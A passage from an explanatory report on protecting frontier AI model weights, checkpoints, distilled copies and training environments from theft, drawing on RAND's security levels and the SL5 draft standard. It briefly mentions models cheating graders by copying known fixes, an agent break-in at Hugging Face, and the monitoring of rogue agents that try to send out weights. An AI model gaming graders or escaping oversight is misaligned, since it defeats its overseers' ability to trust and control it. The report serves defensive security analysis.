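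A checkpoint from the end of pre-training is much more useful to a thief. By that point, the K2 Team had trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion of the roughly 17.3 trillion tokens it used in total, not counting reinforcement learning. The thief wouldn't need the optimizer state to continue training, either. The K2 Team discarded its own partway through pre-training and continued from the weights alone for another 8 trillion tokens.

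Such a checkpoint can also stay valuable for a long time. Kourabi and Patel (2026) claim in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o, and that later training alone produced 18 months of improvement. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* says that Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 also share a base. If that's right, someone who stole the base of one release would already have the base of the next.

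### Compressed copies and smaller siblings

An 8-bit copy of a model is nearly as good as the original. In tests published in 2025, Eldar Kurtic and colleagues found an 8-bit floating-point format effectively lossless for Meta's Llama 3.1 models at every size.

At 4 bits, a copy's accuracy depends more on how engineers make it. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) reports that 4-bit models trained to imitate the originals came close to the accuracy of the 16-bit versions on a wide range of tasks. The method was stable even when the training text was random tokens. According to *ReSET*, however, small errors can build up over a long chain of reasoning, so a copy that does well on short questions may do worse on those that need long reasoning.

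If a developer serves customers from a 4-bit copy, a thief who steals that copy gets the same model that customers pay for. The developer has already compressed the weights, so the thief doesn't have to run a suspicious compression job on the developer's servers.

The smaller models that developers distil from their large ones often end up in more places than the originals. DeepSeek's experiment distilling R1 into Qwen models of several sizes shows how much ability the smaller models can keep.

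| Model | Parameters | Share of R1's size | AIME-2024 mathematics | LiveCodeBench programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 billion | 100 percent | 79.8 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 4.8 percent | 72.6 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 2.1 percent | 69.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 1 percent | 55.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.2 percent | 28.9 | 16.9 |

The 14-billion-parameter model kept 87 percent of R1's mathematics score and 81 percent of its programming score at a fiftieth of the size. At 8 bits per parameter, it would take 31 hours to send at 1 megabit per second. However, distillation works especially well for mathematics and programming, and small models tend to struggle with long tasks. The K2 Team found that extensive training on such tasks left its smaller models prone to repetitive loops, and added another stage of training to correct this.

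An adapter made for a closed model is worth little without that model. But if a company has fine-tuned an open-weight model, a thief can download the base model for free, and the adapter may contain everything the company wanted to keep secret.

### Practice tasks and graders

After pre-training, developers improve a model with post-training data, such as worked solutions and examples of good answers. These collections vary greatly in size. The K2 Team used 330 billion tokens for one late stage of its largest model's training. At 2 bytes per token, that data would take up 660 gigabytes, almost as much as the finished 16-bit weights.

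Reinforcement learning also needs environments. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe an environment as the actions a model can take and the setting in which it takes them, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task is the goal the model has to achieve there. A grader then scores the attempt, often by running a test or having another model compare the result with a list of criteria.

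Much of the work goes into graders that a model can't fool. For example, a model asked to fix a program may find the correct fix in a later version of the code and copy it. Barber and Denain's interviewees said resistance to such cheating is the most important sign of quality and takes many rounds of correction. Someone who steals a finished grader benefits from those corrections. If they steal tasks with reference solutions, they can also use them as ordinary training examples.

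Barber and Denain say most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a detailed copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. In *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese account of a discussion among SemiAnalysis' analysts, 许 puts the best software-engineering tasks above $10,000 each and says laboratories' data budgets will exceed $10 billion this year.

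Computing still costs the largest developers more than environments do. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025, according to a press report that Barber and Denain cite. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Environment prices show what a developer would pay to replace stolen tasks, not how much the tasks would improve a thief's model.

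### The least guarded item sets the level of protection

RAND's warning about less secure copies of the weights also applies to anything else that would give a thief enough of the model's value. The developer's real protection is:

the lowest (cost to steal + cost to make usable) among the items that would satisfy the thief

Suppose a rival laboratory would have to spend $50 million to steal a model's final weights, which it could use immediately. Stealing a checkpoint from the end of pre-training would cost only $5 million, because it is stored in a backup that more people can open. Finishing the model would cost another $15 million. The laboratory could therefore get a finished model for $20 million, even if the developer spent more on protecting the final weights.

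If finishing the model cost $60 million instead, the final weights would be the cheaper target. A developer therefore can't rank its files by sensitivity alone, because the ranking also depends on what the thief can do with them. A criminal group with one server couldn't afford to finish a leading model, but it could use a smaller version the day it stole it.

The formula treats each item separately, so it can understate a developer's risk. For example, an adapter stolen from one system and a base model stolen from another may together give an attacker what they need, even if neither would alone.

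### When this overstates the danger

An old checkpoint may be worse than a model that anyone can download. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so an abandoned experiment from two years ago would rarely be worth stealing. OpenAI's long use of one base model suggests that an old model can still be valuable, but OpenAI also had the computing power and training material to keep improving it.

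Training tasks require even more computing. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a model makes 64 attempts at each task and uses 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $480 per task in a single run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task five times. Mechanize sells such tasks and uses these figures to argue that developers should pay more for them, so its estimate may be high.

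DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with 24,667 coding tasks, according to Kourabi and Patel. Based on Mechanize's figures, one run through that many tasks would use 789 billion tokens and cost nearly $12 million. The eight-GPU server in the earlier example would need about two years to process that many tokens, and longer in practice because most of the tokens would be output. A criminal group would therefore gain almost nothing from the tasks, but a large laboratory could use them immediately.

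A large laboratory may not need to steal training tasks and environments. DeepSeek took its coding tasks from GitHub. ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies that sell training data or environments to Chinese laboratories, and says the laboratories have reportedly bought exactly the same products that Anthropic and OpenAI bought. Forbes put the six largest Chinese laboratories' spending with American data companies at about $500 million a year, though EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this figure includes much more than environments. Theft matters most for exclusive tasks and tasks a developer built itself. Even these lose value as models improve, because a newer model can help write replacements.

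The principle is therefore most worrying for late checkpoints, compressed copies and strong smaller models, which already contain most of the expensive work.

### What is known about the safeguards

Leading developers have published very little about how they protect checkpoints, smaller versions and training material. Their security policies focus on model weights, but outsiders can't tell whether a half-trained checkpoint or a small internal model gets the same protection as the final version. Developers also don't disclose how many people can copy their graders.

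RAND's 2024 study left out training data and source code, though RAND acknowledged that both need protection. The other RAND study, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, covers know-how but not data.

Small suppliers also hold some training material. According to Kourabi and Patel, most companies that build environments have fewer than 20 employees. Even if a developer protects its own copy of a task as carefully as its weights, the task can still leak from the company that wrote it.

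A breach at Mercor, a much larger supplier whose clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, shows how this could happen. In March 2026 attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free program that Mercor and thousands of other companies used. The altered versions were online for about 40 minutes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach exposed about 4 terabytes of data, based on court filings and the hackers' own claims. About 3 terabytes of that was interview videos and identity documents.

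The AI companies were more worried about their criteria for choosing data, their instructions for labelling it and their training strategies, which could fit in a few megabytes of documents. No public account establishes that the attackers got this material. Mercor confirmed the attack but wouldn't say whether anyone had accessed its customers' data, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. Meta reportedly suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects.

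## What protection these properties make achievable

A developer can combine the defences described so far into one design that covers the final weights and everything else worth stealing, such as late checkpoints and strong smaller models. How well the design works depends mainly on who uses the model and where. A company that restricts a model to a few dozen employees can use nearly every property that makes weights easier to protect than other secrets. It loses some of those advantages when it serves the public, and more when it installs the model on other people's premises.

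### The combined design

The developer keeps every complete copy on an isolated network in a guarded building. Staff and programs use the weights only through restricted interfaces, and very few people can reach the files themselves. Separate equipment limits how much data can leave, and the hardware encrypts the weights in memory.

| Element | Property it relies on | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
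| Few stored copies on an isolated network | One stored copy can supply many servers | Another copy exists in a backup or at a cloud partner |
| Restricted interfaces | Most work doesn't require anyone to read the numbers | The interface has a flaw, or a researcher needs the raw weights |
| A cap on outgoing data | The weights are much larger than the answers | The answers add up to more than a compressed copy, or someone carries out a drive |
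| Encrypted memory | Only the processors need the decrypted numbers | An attacker tampers with the hardware, or the approved program leaks |
| Few people with direct access | A handful of people can manage a file that thousands use | An attacker recruits one of them, or breaks in without their help |

Some protections make up for gaps in others. An employee with authority to copy the weights can bypass the restricted interface, but still has to transfer a terabyte despite the cap or carry a drive past the guards. An intruder who finds a flaw in the approved program may be able to read the decrypted weights, but still has to get them out under the same cap.

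RAND counts a layer of defence as independent only if it should hold after all the others have failed. If an attacker has the same chance p of beating each of n such layers, the chance of beating them all is:

pⁿ

If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of defeating each layer, the chance of defeating all of them is 25 percent for the two layers of SL3, 6 percent for the four of SL4 and 0.4 percent for the eight of SL5. Ten separate attempts would give the attacker a 48 percent chance of at least one success against four layers, but only 4 percent against eight. The calculation does not hold if the layers share a weak point. For example, a single administrator who controls the interface, the encryption keys and the logs could defeat three layers.

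The developer also has to choose the size of the cap. For SL4, RAND suggests that all network connections together send out no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size per year, but says this threshold needs more research. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year. A thief who used the whole allowance would need almost three years to send the 144-gigabyte compressed copy in the running example.

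At SL5, RAND adds a limit of 50 gigabytes a month on everything that leaves the isolated network, including drives and documents. Under this limit alone, a thief could take out the same compressed copy in under three months, so the limit suits models much larger than a terabyte. However, several people must also review and approve each transfer, and the stricter SL4 limit still applies to the network connections. RAND also advises companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they are in memory, because they can be compressed and because a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities.

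### Three ways to use a model

The table compares what the design could achieve in three settings. The attacker classes in the first row are judgments based on RAND's benchmarks and the evidence in earlier sections, and nobody has tested them against real attackers.

| | Small team inside the company | Public service from many data centres | Installation at customers' sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest attackers it could plausibly stop now | Most OC4 operations | OC3 | OC2 if the customer may be dishonest, or up to OC4 at a trusted, well-guarded site |
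| Main weakness | Insiders and tampered equipment | Large output and many sites | The customer controls the machine |
| Cost in research speed | High | Low if researchers have a separate copy | Low |
| Cost in availability | No public access, and slow repairs | Slower to add servers when demand rises | Restarts may have to wait for a key |
| Cost in money | Tens of millions of dollars a year for security staff, plus the building | Possibly hundreds of millions a year for extra servers | Guards, inspections and special hardware at every site |

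#### A small team inside the company

Suppose 50 employees use a 1-terabyte model and read its answers for eight hours every working day. Each can read about 120,000 words a day, or 160,000 tokens, which take up 320 kilobytes. Together they need 16 megabytes a day, or 4 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days. That is 0.4 percent of the model's size, far below the 5 percent limit. At that rate, the 144-gigabyte copy would take 36 years to send.

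A state would therefore do better to recruit an insider, break into the building or tamper with equipment before it arrives. For a company with only basic security, RAND's experts estimated a 60 to 80 percent chance that bribery by an OC4 operation would advance a theft, though not necessarily complete it, and a chance above 80 percent for an OC5 operation. For planting a job candidate, they estimated 40 to 60 percent for OC4 and above 80 percent for OC5.

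The SL4 measures should lower those chances considerably. RAND wants people with direct access to go through a programme like the US military's for staff who handle nuclear weapons. Guards and electronic systems must also prevent any one or two people from reaching the machines without further approval. Current chips don't meet all of RAND's conditions for SL4, which include audited code for all hardware and memory encryption that resists physical attack, so the guarded building has to make up for what the chips lack.

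The main drawback is slower research. At SL4, only approved programs may run on devices with access to the weights, and RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so much outside code. A company would have to make them safe or write its own. If each new piece of code then takes a day to test and approve, a researcher who used to try five versions a day can try only one.

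Security staff cost a leading developer much less than computing does. RAND wants an SL4 team of about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of capable state hackers. If each costs $400,000 a year, the team costs $40 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent money on computing at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, about a thousand times as much. A leading developer can easily afford the staff, but it could lose its lead over rivals if it were delayed by a few months.

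#### A public service

A busy public service can't keep to RAND's suggested SL4 limit of 50 gigabytes a year. A site that sends out as much text as DeepSeek's service did in early 2025 would reach the limit in less than four hours. OpenAI's developer interface, by the earlier estimate, would reach it in about 19 minutes. Even if the text were compressed to 9 percent of its original size, the DeepSeek-sized site would reach the limit in less than two days.

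The developer has to rely more on encrypted memory, a security team that reacts quickly, and checks that answers are genuine. These measures could plausibly stop a criminal group with ten professionals and a budget of $1 million, if every cloud partner applies them as strictly as the developer does. Stopping a determined state is much harder. In 2024, RAND thought off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice were not enough to defend an internet-connected system against a capable state.

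Confidential computing may be the largest expense. A 20 percent slowdown would add 625 servers to the 2,500 estimated for OpenAI's developer interface. With eight GPUs per server, at the median rental price of $5.45 per GPU per hour, the added servers would cost about $240 million a year. That figure could be far too high, since the server count is a rough estimate and some tests found a much smaller slowdown. The developer also can't rent whatever machines are free when demand jumps, because each new site has to meet the same security requirements.

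This need not affect researchers much if they work on a separate, better protected copy. But a thief can attack the public service instead, as long as it runs the same model.

#### Installation at customers' sites

A cap on outgoing data gives little protection when the customer owns the outgoing cable. A limit on how many employees may handle the files doesn't bind the customer's staff, who can open the machine in private. Only the hardware then protects the weights from a dishonest customer. Chuang's team spent less than $1,000 building its device for attacking such hardware, so a group with professional skills and its own machine to study might well succeed.

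If the customer is trustworthy, the weights are about as safe as the customer's building. A defence agency with an isolated network could protect them as well as the developer does, or better. A hospital or a bank branch probably couldn't. The customer's government also matters. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly, but warns that companies are much harder to protect where the intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil.

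Storing the weights at more sites also makes theft more likely. If each of 20 sites has an independent 2 percent chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent. A developer can reduce the loss from a theft by installing only an older or smaller model at customers' sites and keeping its best model at its own.

### Why RAND thought SL5 was out of reach

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Companies still had to develop many of the measures it called for, some would take years to put in place, and achieving all of them would probably require help from national security agencies. But SL5 didn't need a scientific breakthrough, because RAND had left out measures that required novel research or might never work.

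The obstacles were greatest for models in production use, meaning those that serve customers or a company's own staff. A company can keep a model it is only training or studying on a completely isolated network, which is expensive but uses familiar technology. For production models, RAND wanted the equivalent of a hardware security module, which it said needed more research and development. It expected public services, internal deployments and customers' sites to use such devices.

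RAND's experts disagreed about whether the higher levels are worth building. Some thought the SL3 measures already stop every attacker, in which case SL4 and SL5 add expense but no protection. Others thought no system can seriously hinder an OC5 operation, which would mean a developer has to plan for the theft of any model it builds.

The experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which ones improved security most, so a company that can't afford all of them gets little guidance on what to build first. RAND generally advises finishing one level before starting the next, but beginning early on higher-level measures that take years.

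### What the SL5 Standard proposes

The SL5 Task Force is working on the slow items. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, its co-leader Lisa Thiergart described it as a group of around 40 people who wanted American AI companies to have the option of SL5 within three years. By March 2026, when Thiergart and colleagues published their draft, its technical group had grown to 100. The task force now aims for 2028 or 2029, and wants a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

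The draft divides a company's systems into two parts. The outer part, the SL5 Network, is isolated and can connect several buildings, including remote offices, but each must meet the draft's physical security rules. The Weight Enclaves are inside this network and contain the machines that need the weights. Only tested and digitally signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.

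Researchers have more freedom in the outer part. AI agents can run experiments there with code that humans haven't fully reviewed, as long as the code stays in a confined environment with few privileges. Security should then slow research less, since many experiments don't need the most valuable weights.

Thiergart and colleagues also want physical protection like that of rooms where the US government handles intelligence secrets. Shielding keeps radio signals in, wireless devices are forbidden, and people enter through a small space between two interlocking doors. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

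The public cannot reach any part of the SL5 Network. Thiergart and colleagues use as a main case a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, which they argue gets more of its models' value from internal research than from customers. For that laboratory, SL5 means building the small-team design on a much larger scale. A company that makes its money from a public service would have to keep its best model off the market or protect the public copy in some other way.

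The document is still a preliminary version (0.1), so no company can yet claim to comply with a finished standard. It covers only measures with long lead times and adds them to part of the US government's catalogue of security controls. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers among the participants. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that being named doesn't mean endorsing everything in the draft.

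Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states. They also know of no reliable way to detect malicious content in the data a laboratory brings in for training.

Hardware protection also has a gap. Cloud companies now sell confidential computing on GPUs, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area in the central processor to isolate their memory and check their code. They want the accelerator to protect itself even when an attacker controls the rest of the server.

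Checking each operation separately isn't enough either. One approved operation might copy a table of numbers to another part of memory, and a second might send out whatever is stored there as an answer. Both are harmless in normal use, but together they can leak the weights. One possible solution is to check the sequence of tasks an accelerator runs, as Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does. Another is to combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of those can leak the weights. A company could do this without waiting for a chipmaker, but its engineers would have to write more complicated code.

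### Stronger tools for weaker attackers

Attackers have also changed since 2024. Nevo, who led RAND's study, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources than a state. The study's attacker classes are based on the assumption that skill and unknown software flaws are expensive.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra support the warning. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. The model also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary account full control. RAND requires four independent layers at SL4 partly because it expects state hackers to have many previously unknown flaws available.

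A criminal group with such a model would still lack a state's spies, front companies and influence over suppliers, but its attacks on software might look more like an OC4 operation than an OC3 one. This weakens restricted interfaces and encrypted memory more than the other elements, because both depend on complicated programs being free of serious mistakes. It has much less effect on a cable that is physically too slow to carry the weights out, or on a locked door with a guard. Developers can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software, but they have to do so before an attacker finds one.

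### What developers claim in 2026

OpenAI tightened its security as soon as it suspected how capable Astra was. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, August 7, 2026) lists stronger protection and encryption for model weights, isolated test environments and restricted network access. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

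OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Many Astra projects were still waiting to move to the new systems on August 18, and OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on August 28.

These costs don't show how well OpenAI protects its weights. The changes followed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and most of them aim to stop models from escaping or misbehaving. OpenAI says Astra could cause severe cyber harm if malicious people used it or if the model took unauthorised actions. It doesn't list theft of the weights as a third way, even though a thief could remove the safeguards against both. But network isolation and fewer permanent privileges would also hinder a thief.

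OpenAI also monitors its models' actions, which it estimates takes about 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a suspicious action. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An hour is too long if a rogue agent can send out the weights at 1 gigabit per second, because the 144-gigabyte copy would take only 19 minutes. With a cap of 100 megabits per second, it would take more than three hours, which would leave time to stop it. Monitoring and a cap therefore work much better together than either does alone.

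None of OpenAI's three announcements gives a RAND security level, an output limit or the number of people who can copy the weights, so outsiders can't use the announcements to place the company on RAND's scale.

Anthropic has published more about the attackers it aims to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the original 2023 policy used "if-then" commitments: if a model had certain dangerous abilities, it would need stricter protection against misuse and theft. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company had also promised to pause development if it couldn't add the required protection in time. Anthropic now argues that some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind.

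Anthropic's remaining commitment is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Their scope excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, so it is narrower than SL4's. It also excludes some insiders, and in that respect it is narrower than SL3's. Anthropic publishes risk reports under the new policy, but these are its own assessments, not independent tests of its security.

Google DeepMind has tied its policy more directly to RAND's scale. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Google made these recommendations for future models, without claiming to have already reached those levels.

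Outside checks have mostly not tested how hard model weights are to steal. OpenAI said that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities, but such tests show how dangerous a stolen copy would be. NCC Group's review of Amazon's Nitro servers is more relevant to theft, but it covers one cloud company's machines, not a developer's staff, backups or research systems.

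Even at SL2, RAND calls for an accredited outside company to review the system and try to break in. At SL3, an elite team gets generous funding, the source code and an employee's login, so that it can test what an insider could do. SL4 adds repeated attempts to get the weights out, starting from inside the protected system. OpenAI's announcements report no outside test of this kind. A developer could publish what access the testers had, which class of attacker they imitated and how far they got, without revealing the details of its defences.
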